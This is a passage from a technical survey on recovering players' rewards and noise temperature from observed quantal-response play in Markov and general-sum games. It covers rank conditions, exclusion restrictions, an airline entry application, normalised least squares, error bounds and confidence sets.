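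For the firm that pays 9 to enter and receives 10 when it leaves, entering and staying out have the same Q-value when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, entering is worth 4 less than staying out. The rewards are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot infer the size of the weights on Q from the size of the rewards alone.

An observer who knows the transitions and discount factor can work with the weights on the rewards instead. Suppose r(s,a,b) is the inner product of φ(s,a,b) and a weight vector ω. Let φ̄(s,a,b) be the current features plus the expected discounted sum of all later features under the observed strategies, and let h̄(s,a,b) be the expected discounted sum of later differences H(μ) − H(ν). Then

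Q(s,a,b) = φ̄(s,a,b)·ω + τh̄(s,a,b).

Substituting this into each state's equations gives a system Aω = τz. The matrix A comes from φ̄ in the same way that X comes from φ, and z is y minus the corresponding differences in h̄. The observer can compute both A and z. If A has full column rank, z is not zero, and the length of ω is known, the observer can determine the temperature as in a one-shot game. With this system, the constant cancels in the weather game, and the observer correctly recovers a reward of 2 for a find and 0 for a miss.

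### Simulations of Markov games

Liao and colleagues tested their method in a game with four states, six steps and five actions per player. The true reward weights were (0.8, −0.6) at every step, and they gave the method the correct temperature, 2. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each sample size.

| Samples | Reward error | Play error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
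| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Sampling error normally falls with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as much data should reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. The play error fell by nearly that much, a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7, to 1.44 rather than the expected 0.78. Liao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that their reward estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth as the data grow. The table supports convergence for play but not for rewards, whose error seems to be levelling off well above zero.

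The additive ambiguity could explain the difference. As described, the experiment's features depend only on the players' actions, so the rewards are the same in every state. If so, the continuation value is also the same in every state, and it adds the same constant to every entry of Q at each step. If the two features can be combined into a constant, play doesn't identify the weight on it. If they can't, Q isn't linear in the features, and the method leaves out the constant, as in the weather game. Either problem would normally leave an error in the rewards that more data can't remove, even though the estimates of play could still converge.

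Virk and colleagues simulated a game with eight states, five actions per player, six features, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.5. The stacked system had 64 equations for six weights. When they gave the method the transition probabilities, the errors in the weights, the temperature and the rewards all fell at close to the square-root rate. When they instead estimated the transitions from the same data, the reward error was almost as small.

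This robustness comes partly from the method, which uses the transitions only in its last step. Errors in the transitions can't affect the estimated weights or temperature, and they affect the rewards only to the extent that V differs between states. The simulation drew the transition probabilities at random, so most actions led to a broad mix of states. The same errors would matter more where one action leads to a much better state than another. The simulation also drew the same number of samples in every state, but ordinary play may rarely reach some states.

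The test doesn't check the assumptions about Q, because Virk and colleagues built them into the data. They first generated a linear Q whose weights had length 1, gave the method that length, and then calculated the rewards from the Bellman equation. A harder test would start with simple rewards, solve the game and check whether the method could recover those rewards from the resulting play.

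## Other opponents and other games as a source of rank

An observer can add equations by stacking the states of one game or by watching the same player face opponents who behave differently. The second method works even when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

### Separate payoffs for each player

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices provide information about the same payoff matrix. In a general-sum game, the row player's payoffs U(a,b) and the column player's payoffs W(a,b) are separate unknowns. Write D(a,b) = U(a,b) − U(1,b) for what the row player gains by choosing action a instead of action 1 when the opponent chooses b. The row player's logit equations are then

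Σ_b ν(b)D(a,b) = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for a = 2, …, m.

One equilibrium gives m − 1 of these equations for (m − 1)n unknown differences. If each player has ten actions, that is nine equations for 90 unknowns. The column player's equations contain only W, so they don't constrain these differences.

Now suppose the opponent switches to another strategy while U stays the same. Each of the row player's actions gets a new equation with the same unknowns. If N is the matrix whose rows are the observed opponent strategies, the equations for action a are

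N D(a,·) = τy(a),

where y(a) lists the log-ratios for that action, one for each opponent strategy. If N has rank n, the observer can recover every difference up to the scale τ. This takes at least n opponent strategies that together span all n dimensions. A strategy that is a weighted average of the others adds nothing.

Another opponent would resolve the ambiguity in the advertising example. Company A's average gain from television was 6 points when its rival used television 40% of the time. Either A gained 6 points whatever the rival did, or it gained 2 points when only A advertised there and 12 when both did. Against a rival that uses television 80% of the time, A's average gain would still be 6 in the first case but 10 in the second.

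### Changes that affect only the rival

The method needs a variable that changes the rival's behaviour without changing the player's own payoffs. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the variable from the player's payoffs. For example, a rise in a rival airline's costs makes the rival less likely to fly a route, but doesn't change what another airline earns there for any given choice by the rival.

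*Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2007) shows why such restrictions are necessary. Its framework covers repeated interaction and includes one-shot QRE as the special case in which players put no weight on the future. If each firm decides only whether to be active, its behaviour gives one equation per state. But its payoff table has four entries per state with two firms and 32 with five, because each additional firm doubles the number of action combinations.

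They propose two restrictions:

- A firm's payoff does not depend on its rivals' state variables, only on its own state and on everyone's actions.
- The payoff from one action is known. For example, an inactive firm earns zero.

With these restrictions, the observer can recover the remaining payoffs if the stacked equations have full rank and each firm's state variable takes at least as many values as the firm has actions. The second condition is needed because, when a firm's own state is held fixed, each of its actions has one equation for every combination of rivals' states and one unknown payoff for every combination of rivals' actions. There must therefore be at least as many combinations of rivals' states as of rivals' actions.

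Hao and colleagues use a rival's past decisions as its state variable. A rival that is already in the market does not have to pay the entry cost again, so it is more likely to be active today. Its history does not otherwise affect the firm's current profit.

*Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2006) gives the corresponding result for one-shot games. In its example of market entry, a firm's profit depends on market conditions and on how many rivals the firm expects to enter. Market conditions also affect how many rivals it expects, so the observer has trouble separating the two effects. A variable such as a rival's productivity helps because it affects the firm only through the rival's decision. The paper's theorem requires as many values of such variables as there are combinations of rival actions, and the matrix of the rivals' action probabilities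 at those values must be invertible.

Bajari and colleagues also set the payoff from one action to zero, which turns the differences D into payoff levels.

### A café and a theatre

Suppose a café decides each evening whether to stay open late, and the theatre next door decides at the same time whether to put on a late show. Let d1 be the café's gain from staying open when there is a show, and d2 its gain when there isn't.

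At first the theatre puts on a show half the time, and the café stays open half the time, so its log-odds of staying open are 0. The city then subsidises late shows. The theatre now puts one on 80% of the time, and the café stays open 75% of the time, with log-odds of log 3. If the subsidy affects the café only through the theatre's decisions, the equations are

0.5d1 + 0.5d2 = 0

0.8d1 + 0.2d2 = τ log 3.

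The top equation gives d2 = −d1. Substituting this into the other equation gives 0.6d1 = 1.10τ, so d1 = 1.83τ and d2 = −1.83τ. The café is better off open when there is a show and closed when there isn't.

If the subsidy had raised the frequency of shows to only 51%, the two strategies would still be independent and the rank would still be 2. But the bottom equation would become 0.02d1 = τ times the café's new log-odds, so the observer would divide any error in the log-odds by 0.02 instead of 0.6.

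| | Shows rise to 80% | Shows rise to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Café's new log-odds | 1.10 | 0.037 |
| Smallest singular value of N | 0.286 | 0.010 |
| Change in d1 if the new log-odds are off by 0.05 | 0.083τ | 2.5τ |

An error of 0.05 is typical when the observer estimates log-odds near zero from 1,600 evenings. With the small subsidy, this error is larger than the log-odds and could reverse the sign of d1. The observer would need about 900 times as many evenings to reduce the error's effect from 2.5τ to 0.083τ.

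The observer also has to estimate the theatre's strategies. After 1,600 evenings, the estimated frequency of shows has a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point change that is supposed to identify the payoffs.

### How many rival policies are enough

Liu and Lin work out how much variation in rivals' behaviour a dynamic game requires. They assume the observer knows the discount factor and the noise distribution. A policy specifies how a rival plays in every state, and a policy environment is a setting in which the rivals follow particular policies. The player's payoffs are the same in all environments.

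Let M be the number of states. In each state and for each of the player's own actions, the payoff is a weighted sum of K independent features of the rivals' actions. One of these features, or a combination of them, is a constant. The weights can differ freely between states and between the player's own actions. To identify all the payoffs except for one overall constant, the observer needs at least

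(MK − 1)/(M − 1)

policy environments, rounded up. With suitable variation in the transitions, this number is also enough. The table shows what it means for a game with 12 states and three rivals, each of which is either active or inactive.

| How rivals affect the payoff | K | Policy environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| Through the number of active rivals, each adding the same amount | 2 | 3 |
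| Each rival has its own effect | 4 | 5 |
| Each rival and each pair has its own effect | 7 | 8 |
| Every combination has its own effect | 8 | 9 |

A simpler payoff function reduces the number of environments needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of rivals. With ten rivals and 12 states, a payoff function with a separate effect for each rival requires 12 environments, while an unrestricted one requires 1,117.

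Two theatre strategies were enough to recover the café's payoff differences, but the formula gives three when K is 2 because payoff levels also matter in a dynamic game. A player who can influence the next state cares how much it will earn there, even if it will earn the same amount whichever action it takes there.

### Why new transitions are no substitute

Liu and Lin prove that an observer with too few rival policies cannot make up for them with data from markets where the state evolves differently. For example, a firm might be in a market with two states, where its rival is active half the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 2. Suppose the firm also receives a bonus of 2 whenever the rival is active in state 1 and a bonus of 4 whenever it is active in state 2, whatever the firm itself does.

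The firm expects a bonus of 1 per period in both states, so the bonus gives it no reason to change its action today or to steer the game towards either state. This is true for any transition probabilities, so no new transition law can reveal the bonus, but a new rival policy can. If the rival becomes active half the time in both states, the firm expects a bonus of 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and it will favour actions that lead to state 2.

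This argument also gives the formula. A change in payoffs that does not depend on the player's own action has MK free numbers. It stays hidden in an environment if its average is the same in all M states, which imposes M − 1 equations. After E environments, at least MK − (M − 1)E dimensions of hidden changes remain. At least one dimension always remains, because adding the same constant to every payoff stays hidden in every environment.

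New rival policies can't always replace new transitions either. If the transitions stay the same, changing the rivals' policies doesn't reveal the potential shaping described earlier. The observer therefore needs at least two transition laws if payoffs can depend on the rivals' actions in any way. For a game with two states, two own actions and two rival actions, which has eight payoffs, Liu and Lin find that three rival policies give a rank of 6 under one transition law and 7 under two. A rank of 7 leaves only the constant undetermined. If K is smaller than the number of rival action combinations, one transition law can be enough, though it may take more policies.

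### When rival policies barely differ

Policies of 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% can satisfy the rank condition, but they provide very little information. Liu and Lin measure this with the smallest singular value of the stacked matrix, ignoring the overall constant. Let η be the largest distance between any rival's policy and a common baseline. Let d be the largest number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff function, so d is 1 if each rival has a separate effect and 2 if pairs of rivals have effects of their own. Then either the rank condition fails or

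smallest singular value ≤ κη^d,

where κ does not depend on the number of policy environments, the number of transition laws or the transition probabilities.

The exponent comes from the independence of the rivals' private shocks. Because the rivals choose independently given the state, the probability that two of them are both active is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two rivals are each active half the time in the baseline, and let b1 and b2 equal 1 when the corresponding rival is active and 0 otherwise. The feature (b1 − 0.5)(b2 − 0.5) captures their interaction, and its average is zero if either rival stays at 50%. If both move to 51%, its average is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, whereas the average of a feature that depends on one rival alone, such as b1 − 0.5, is 0.01.

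To prove the bound, Liu and Lin consider a payoff that has this kind of interaction and does not depend on the player's own action. It cannot affect current payoff differences, so it can influence choices only through the value of future states. Its average is at most proportional to η^d in each state, and the continuation value can magnify that by at most 2γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 38 for γ = 0.95, but it doesn't grow as the policies get closer together, so it can't offset the shrinking average.

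The variance of an estimate in the weakest direction is inversely proportional to the sample size and to the square of the singular value. If policy differences shrink to a tenth, the bound implies that the observer needs 100 times as much data for the same precision when d is 1, and 10,000 times as much when d is 2.

Simulations of entry games show the same pattern. With one rival and 2,000 markets, the confidence interval for a payoff that depends on the rival widened from 0.30 to 8.77 as η fell from 0.4 to 0.02. The interval for a payoff that does not depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11.

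Liu and Lin's intervals allow for errors in the estimated rival policies, and hence in the matrix, which conventional intervals often treat as known. In simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, conventional 95% intervals contained the true rival-dependent payoff only 75% to 78% of the time, while Liu and Lin's confidence set contained the true payoffs 95% of the time. With 500 markets, their confidence set contained the true payoffs less than 80% of the time, so it needs a fairly large sample.

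### American Airlines and Southwest

Liu and Lin apply these ideas to American Airlines' choice of US routes from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. An airline counts as active on a route if it makes at least 12 departures in a quarter. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes. Southwest is active in 95.4% of those route-quarters, so its behaviour varies little.

Dividing the data into six groups by time period and route length provides different rival policies. There are 12 states, defined by demand and by whether each airline was active in the previous quarter. American has separate payoffs for when Southwest is active and when it is not, which makes 48 unknowns. The matrix has rank 42, below the 47 that would identify everything except the constant.

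Southwest's policies appear to differ considerably between the groups, with a measured dispersion of 1.24 out of a maximum of 2. However, half of the group-state combinations have about eight observations or fewer, so a single decision can move an estimated probability by 12 percentage points or more. Correcting for sampling noise lowers the dispersion to 0.68. Liu and Lin also try four other ways of grouping the data or defining the states. In three of the five versions, the differences are no larger than chance could produce.

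Even the most precisely measured payoff contrast that depends on Southwest has a confidence interval 52.7 units wide, where one unit is the temperature. American's observed log-odds span only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would require an estimated 35 times as much information as the data contain. The data also fail to reject a model in which Southwest has no effect on American's payoffs.

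American may still respond to Southwest, but it almost always faces Southwest on these routes, so an observer has few chances to see what it does when Southwest is absent. In other studies, the observer can measure how much rivals' policies vary before estimating any payoffs, and so find out early whether the data are likely to answer the question.

### When the player's own payoffs change too

The answer for the café depends on the subsidy having affected it only through the theatre. Suppose the city also added late buses, which bring customers to the café whether or not there is a show. A café that doesn't care about the theatre, and whose gain from staying open rises from 0 to 1.10τ because of the buses, would also stay open 50% of the time before the change and 75% afterwards. The observer would wrongly conclude that d1 is 1.83τ and d2 is −1.83τ.

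The mistake is easier to make when the rival's strategies are similar. If shows rise only to 51%, a change of 0.05τ in the café's own payoffs shifts the estimate of d1 by 2.5τ. This shift is as large as the one caused by a sampling error of 0.05 in the log-odds, but more data would not reduce it.

Differences between groups of markets can cause this problem even if no one's payoffs change. Suppose that in lively towns the theatre puts on a show on 90% of nights and the café opens on 80%, while in quiet towns the figures are 50% and 40%. A café's payoff doesn't depend on whether there is a show. If a quarter of northern towns and three-quarters of southern towns are lively, the average frequency of shows rises from 60% in the north to 80% in the south, and the average frequency of cafés opening rises from 50% to 70%. An observer who treats north and south as two policy environments would infer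 that a café gains 1.69τ from opening on show nights and loses 2.54τ from opening on other nights.

Liu and Lin call this a composition effect and acknowledge that their airline data may contain it, because routes of different lengths differ in other ways and fuel prices changed over time. They therefore treat the corrected dispersion of 0.68 as an upper limit on the useful variation.

Observing play against more than n rival strategies allows a partial check of the model. With the payoffs from the original café example, the café should open 25% of the time if the theatre puts on a show 20% of the time. A café that responds only to the buses would open 50% or 75% of the time, depending on whether they are running. If the check fails, something is wrong with the model, but the cause may or may not be a change in payoffs.

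A change in the player's own payoffs is harmless if the observer knows its form. In an introductory example, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler consider two firms whose profits are proportional to demand, which can be 1, 2 or 3. Each firm has two unknowns: its profit per unit of demand when it is alone and when its rival is also active. The three levels of demand give three equations for each firm, which can determine both unknowns if the rival's probability of being active varies with demand.

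### When markets are in different equilibria

Unlike a zero-sum game, a general-sum game can have several QREs. Suppose the café and the theatre each gain 3τ by opening when the other opens and lose 3τ by opening when the other doesn't. In one QRE each opens 93% of the time, in another 7%, and in a third 50%.

Suppose the observer has data from many towns with these payoffs. In the north, half of the towns are in the 93% equilibrium and half are in the 7% one. In the south, 80% are in the 93% equilibrium and the rest are in the 7% one. If the observer pools the towns within each region, both players appear to open 50% of the time in the north and 76% in the south. The equations then give d1 = 2.21τ and d2 = −2.21τ, instead of the true values, 3τ and −3τ. The averages don't fit the true payoffs because the logit response is not linear, so the average response to two theatre strategies differs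 from the response to their average.

If the observer can tell which towns are in which equilibrium, they can get the right answer from the same data, because the theatre's strategies of (0.93, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.93) are independent and the café's payoffs are the same in both equilibria. Bajari and colleagues suggest looking for events that change which equilibrium people play without changing their payoffs. In their study of stock analysts' recommendations between 1998 and 2003, they treat a regulator's intervention as such an event. This assumption is another exclusion restriction, and it would fail if the intervention also changed what analysts gained from a favourable recommendation.

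Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler avoid pooling by following the same firms over time. They assume that each firm responds the same way whenever conditions recur, so one history contains only one equilibrium. An observer who combines histories from several markets has to assume that all the markets are in the same equilibrium.

A record of joint play can reveal that the data combine several equilibria. The café's and the theatre's private shocks are independent, so within one equilibrium their decisions are too. In the pooled southern data, both open on 69% of evenings, compared with the 57% expected if they chose independently with the same frequencies. Such a correlation doesn't prove that there are several equilibria, because it can also arise when the players know something about the market that the observer does not, as Liu and colleagues note. If the players also see each other's payoff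 shocks, the model is no longer a QRE. Koh (2026) explains in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* that an unknown rule for selecting equilibria then typically leaves a range of possible payoffs.

### The scale is still unknown

Observing a player against more opponents does not remove the scale ambiguity, because the player's response to each opponent depends only on payoffs divided by temperature. In a general-sum game where players' temperatures can differ, each player has a separate scale, so the observer can't tell whether the café or the theatre has more at stake.

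Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, Bajari and colleagues, and Liu and Lin all fix the scale by taking the distribution of the payoff shocks as known.

Liu and colleagues also use variation in rivals' play, and they leave the noise distribution open. They compare cases in which a player chooses an action equally often against different combinations of rival strategies, so the action's expected payoff advantage must be the same in each case. They still have to choose a unit for payoffs, because if one payoff vector makes these advantages equal, so does any multiple of it.

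An observer who knows the subsidy's amount in dollars could use it to set a scale for the theatre's payoffs. If the café's behaviour varies enough to separate its effect on the theatre from the subsidy's, the observer could work out how strongly the theatre responds to an extra dollar. The café receives none of the money, so its response to the additional shows still gives its payoffs only in units of its own temperature.

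## Estimating rewards and temperature from finite data

An observer with a limited record of play has action counts instead of exact probabilities. Computing X and y from the observed frequencies therefore introduces errors into the estimated rewards and temperature. When X is close to losing full rank, a difference of one round in a hundred can reverse the sign of the estimated rewards.

### Normalised least squares

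Virk and colleagues call their method normalised least squares. It assumes that the observer knows the length C of the reward vector. Hats mark quantities estimated from N rounds of play.

1. Count how often each player takes each action and divide by N, which gives μ̂ and ν̂.
2. Build X̂ and ŷ from these frequencies in the same way as X and y.
3. Regress ŷ on X̂. This means choosing the β̂ that makes the sum of squared differences between X̂β̂ and ŷ as small as possible. If X̂ has full column rank, the answer is β̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀŷ.
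4. Set τ̂ = C/‖β̂‖ and θ̂ = τ̂β̂.

Take the search game in which the searcher chooses place 1 half the time and the hider a third of the time. With C = 1, the true temperature is 0.323 and the true rewards are (0.894, 0.447). Suppose that in 1,000 rounds the searcher chooses place 1 510 times and the hider 320 times, both within one standard error of what we would expect. Then

X̂ = [ −0.32   0.68 ]        ŷ = [ −0.040 ]
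    [  0.51  −0.49 ]            [  0.754 ]

and the regression gives β̂ = (2.59, 1.16), with length 2.84. The estimated temperature is 1/2.84 = 0.352, and the estimated rewards are (0.913, 0.409). The temperature is 9% too high, and the ratio of the rewards is 2.23 instead of 2.

With finite data, the choice of reference action can affect the estimates if there are more equations than unknowns, though it makes no difference with exact play. In 10,000 rounds, the log-frequency of an action with probability 0.2 has an error of about 0.02, while that of an action with probability 0.01 has an error of about 0.1. If the rare action is the reference, the larger error enters every equation for that player. The observer should therefore either choose a common action as the reference or remove the dependence by weighting the equations by their precision, neither of which the published algorithm does.

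### What the error bounds depend on

The error in the regression has an exact formula when X̂ has full column rank:

β̂ − β = X̂⁺[(ŷ − y) − (X̂ − X)β]

The errors in the log-ratios and the design matrix enter through the square brackets, and the pseudoinverse X̂⁺ can magnify them by up to 1/σ̂, where σ̂ is the smallest singular value of X̂. Virk and colleagues' Theorem 4.6 bounds each part. It uses the following quantities:

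- L is the greatest length of any feature vector.
- ξ is a lower limit on the probability of every action.
- σ is the smallest singular value of the true X.
- ε is a limit on the error in the frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most √(2 log(2^(m+1)/δ)/N) for the row player plus the same expression with n for the column player.

Each row of X is an average of feature differences, so its error is proportional to the error in the frequencies. This gives a limit of C_X ε on the error in X, with C_X = 2L√(m + n). Logarithms are more sensitive when probabilities are small, because the slope of log p is 1/p. The limit on the error in y is therefore C_Y ε, with C_Y = √(8(m + n))/ξ. For C = 1 and large enough N, these limits lead to

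‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (8/σ)(C_X + τC_Y)ε

|τ̂ − τ| ≤ (4τ/σ)(C_X + τC_Y)ε.

Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N. They also grow with the number of actions, because m + n appears in C_X, C_Y and ε. Liao and colleagues find the same pattern when the temperature is known, with a bound on the squared error of the payoff matrix proportional to (m² + n² + (m + n)log(1/δ))/N. The constant of proportionality, which they don't state, depends on the probability of the rarest action. With m actions, this probability is at most 1/m, so for a given σ the true dependence on the number of actions is steeper than the expression shows.

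The theorem is useful for its convergence rate, but its constants are far too large for planning a study. One of its conditions on N is that 2(C_X/τ + C_Y)ε/σ be less than 1/(2τ). With ten actions per player, τ = 2 and δ = 0.05, this condition requires about 87 million rounds, even if σ is 1 and every action has a probability close to 0.1. In simulations of games of this size, Virk and colleagues obtained an average error of 0.12 from 10,000 rounds.

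### Noisy players, precise players and unseen actions

The term τC_Y is large for very noisy players because τ is large, and for very precise players because ξ is tiny. To see how these effects trade off, suppose a player has two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, and the observer knows τ. If the player takes the worse action with probability p, the log-odds estimated from N rounds have a standard error of about 1/√(Np(1 − p)), and the standard error of the estimated payoff gap is τ times that.

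| Temperature τ | Probability of the worse action | Expected count in 1,000 rounds | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 269 | 0.071 |
| 0.42 | 0.085 | 85 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 7 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | Usually no estimate |

At τ = 10, the player hardly reacts to the payoffs, so the true log-odds are only 0.1 and sampling error is large relative to them. At τ = 0.2, almost all the information comes from about seven mistakes. Play is most informative between these extremes, when the player makes the worse choice about 8% of the time.

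The estimated temperature is also too low when the players are very noisy. In the earlier game, the row player receives θ1 for choosing action 1 and θ2 whenever the column player chooses action 1. If the rewards have length 1 and τ is 1,000, both players choose almost at random. But in 10,000 rounds their observed log-odds will typically differ from zero by about 0.02, and the regression treats these differences as responses to the rewards. The median estimate of τ is about 42. Sampling noise keeps β̂ away from zero, so the method can't produce a very high estimate of τ without a very long record.

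At the other extreme, a precise player may never take some action. The observed frequency of that action is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the regression has no solution. The error bounds exclude this case by requiring N to be large enough that every estimated probability stays above ξ/2.

An observer could add a small number to every count, but the estimated reward gap would depend heavily on that number. Suppose the reference action occurs 500 times in 1,000 rounds and another action never occurs. The estimated gap between them is 6.2τ if the observer adds 1 to both counts, 6.9τ if they add 0.5, and 10.8τ if they add 0.01. The data alone give only a lower bound on the gap. If the unseen action's probability were above 0.003, it would be absent from fewer than 5% of 1,000-round records, so its reward is probably lower than the reference action's by at least 5.1τ.

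### Simulations with correct assumptions

Virk and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten actions per player and five features. They drew the features and rewards from a normal distribution, scaled the reward vector to length 1, set τ to 2 and averaged over 50 trials. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the errors in θ and τ fell with slopes of −0.49 and −0.48. The theory predicts −0.5, the square-root rate.

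They describe this as confirming the method's statistical efficiency, but the slopes confirm only the convergence rate, since an estimator that always had twice the error would have the same slope. The test also satisfied every assumption of the theorem, because the samples came from an exactly computed QRE and the method received the right features and length.

Virk and colleagues used the same kind of game, with 10,000 rounds, for the comparison with Liao and colleagues' estimator described earlier. To check how much of that estimator's error comes from rescaling, we can multiply the estimates from the oracle, the version given the correct temperature, by 1/2 or 2, which also scales their sampling error.

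| Method | Reported average error in θ | Error predicted from the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, given τ = 2 | 0.140 | |
| Given τ = 1 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| Given τ = 4 | 1.045 | 1.04 |
| Normalised least squares, given the length | 0.124 | 0.12 |

Rescaling and ordinary sampling error therefore explain both large errors. Virk and colleagues point out that assuming τ = 1 makes the error almost four times the oracle's, but that ratio depends on the sample size. With a million rounds, the oracle's error would be about 0.014 and the error from the wrong temperature would still be 0.5, so the ratio would be about 36.

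Normalised least squares beats the oracle even though it has to estimate the temperature, which the oracle is given. Both use the same regression, but normalised least squares then sets the length of θ̂ to its true value, which removes any error in length. The oracle isn't given the length, so it keeps that error. If the errors are equally large in all five dimensions, removing one should multiply the average error by about √(4/5) = 0.89, taking it from 0.140 to 0.125. An oracle given both the length and the temperature could make the same correction. The comparison therefore shows only that the correct length was slightly more useful here than the correct temperature, not that estimating τ adds no error.

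### Leaving out a feature

Virk and colleagues also tested the method with only four of the five features. They compared the direction of the estimated weights with that of the four weights that best approximate the true payoff matrix, and measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between predicted and true play. Both errors fell as the sample grew, and they conclude that the method remains effective for modelling behaviour under mild misspecification.

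This was a favourable case because the features were independent random draws, so the missing one was nearly uncorrelated with the others and omitting it distorted their weights little. In a real market, an omitted cost may be closely related to the features the observer includes. Play in these games is also close to uniform at τ = 2. Averaging over ten opponent actions leaves differences in expected payoff of only about 0.3, so a uniform prediction would give a distance of about 0.06 for each player.

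Neither measure detects errors in scale. If the missing weight is of average size, the vector of the other four has a length of about 0.89, not 1. Setting its length to 1 would raise the estimated temperature from 2 to about 2.24.

The result is worse in the search game. Suppose τ = 1, the true rewards are (2.77, 1.39), and the observer leaves out the feature for place 2. Even with unlimited data, the regression gives θ1 = 0.96τ, about a third of the true value. The best approximation to the payoff matrix would keep the weight at 2.77, because the two features never occur together. The regression gives a different weight because it fits the players' incentives, and each player's incentive to choose place 1 depends on the reward in place 2. The observer does get a warning, because one weight can't satisfy both equations.

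### When sampling noise hides a rank failure

In the search game with equal rewards, both players choose each place half the time and X has rank 1. Observed frequencies will rarely be exactly equal, however, and then X̂ has rank 2. Suppose the searcher chooses place 1 in 51% of rounds and the hider in 49%. The system becomes

X̂ = [ −0.49   0.51 ]        ŷ = [ −0.04 ]
    [  0.51  −0.49 ]            [  0.04 ]

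and its only solution is β̂ = (0.04, −0.04). The true rewards are proportional to (1, 1), so the estimate is at right angles to the truth. The regression fits perfectly and gives no sign of a problem.

Other small deviations give very different estimates. With 2,500 rounds, each frequency has a standard error of 0.01, so every row of this table is a typical sample from the same game. The estimates assume a length of 1.

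| Searcher chooses place 1 | Hider chooses place 1 | θ̂1 | θ̂2 | τ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 17.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 0.505 | −0.70 | −0.72 | 0.12 |

In the bottom two rows, the searcher appears to want to avoid the hider.

A longer record doesn't help. If the observed frequencies are 1/2 + e for the searcher and 1/2 + f for the hider, the two entries of β̂ add up to approximately

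−4(e + f)/(e − f).

More data make e and f smaller, but they shrink together, so their ratio varies as much as before. With a long record, the estimated rewards are usually close to either (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71), with about equal probability. The median estimate of τ is about 0.35 whatever the players' true temperature. An analyst who repeated the study with ten times as much data could estimate rewards of the opposite sign with the same apparent precision.

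Sampling noise can make X̂ full rank when X is not, but only if the rank failure depends on the exact strategies. A constant feature, for example, gives X̂ a column of zeros in every sample, so the failure is visible in the regression.

### Checking the singular values

A simple precaution is to compare σ̂ with the likely error in X̂. Weyl's inequality, which Virk and colleagues use in their proof, shows that the smallest singular values of X̂ and X differ by at most the largest singular value of X̂ − X. If σ̂ exceeds any plausible value of that bound, the true matrix X must have full rank.

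In the example with frequencies of 51% and 49%, σ̂ is 0.02. With 2,500 rounds, a typical error in X̂ is also about 0.02, so the true σ could easily be zero. In the search game where the players choose place 1 with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, σ is 0.164, about eight times the typical error for the same number of rounds.

Estimation requires more data when the rank condition nearly fails. With rewards of 2.2 and 2 at τ = 1, the determinant of X is −0.024, and the observer needs about 22,000 rounds to estimate it with a standard error one-fifth of its magnitude. Liu and Lin's bound on the smallest singular value similarly suggests that more data is needed when rival policies barely differ.

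No single cutoff works for all games, because singular values depend on the units of the features. Counting items instead of boxes can make σ̂ larger without adding any information. Comparing σ̂ with sampling error avoids this problem if both are in the same units.

### Confidence sets

When X may lack full rank, an observer can report a set of parameters instead of one estimate. If τ is known, Liao and colleagues keep every θ that satisfies

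‖X̂θ − τŷ‖² ≤ κ and ‖θ‖² ≤ M.

The threshold κ has to be large enough to allow for sampling error. Its formula uses M, the features, the error in the frequencies and the true probability of each player's rarest action. The observer would have to estimate or assume that probability.

If the thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/N, the confidence set converges to the true set in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other (Theorem 2.7). This distance is at most on the order of 1/√N. For payoffs that fit Nash play, Barbara and colleagues prove rates that no method can improve on.

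For the sample with frequencies of 51% and 49%, Liao and colleagues' formula gives a κ of about 0.11 for 95% confidence when τ = 1, M = 4 and there are 2,500 rounds. The resulting set is a strip about 0.66 wide around the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), cut off where the squared distance from the origin reaches 4. It contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it correctly leaves the sign undetermined. As with exact play, M determines the strip's length.

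For an unknown temperature, Virk and colleagues keep all pairs (θ, τ) with ‖θ‖ = C and τ > 0 that satisfy ‖X̂θ − τŷ‖² ≤ κ. Their Proposition 4.8 requires κ to be at least

(C_X C + C_Y τ_max)²ε²,

where τ_max is a known upper limit on the true temperature. They state that the result contains the entire identified set with probability at least 1 − δ. But the proof applies the limit τ_max to every temperature in the identified set, and the assumption covers only the true one. If both players choose at random in the search game, the identified set includes arbitrarily high temperatures, and no finite κ can admit them all. The confidence set does contain the true parameters with the promised probability, along with every member of the identified set whose temperature is at most τ_max.

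These sets can be very wide. For the same sample, with C = 1, τ_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the required κ is 3.8, so the set contains every reward vector of length 1. The set can't exclude any direction until the sample has about 9,500 rounds.

### Inference that allows for weak identification

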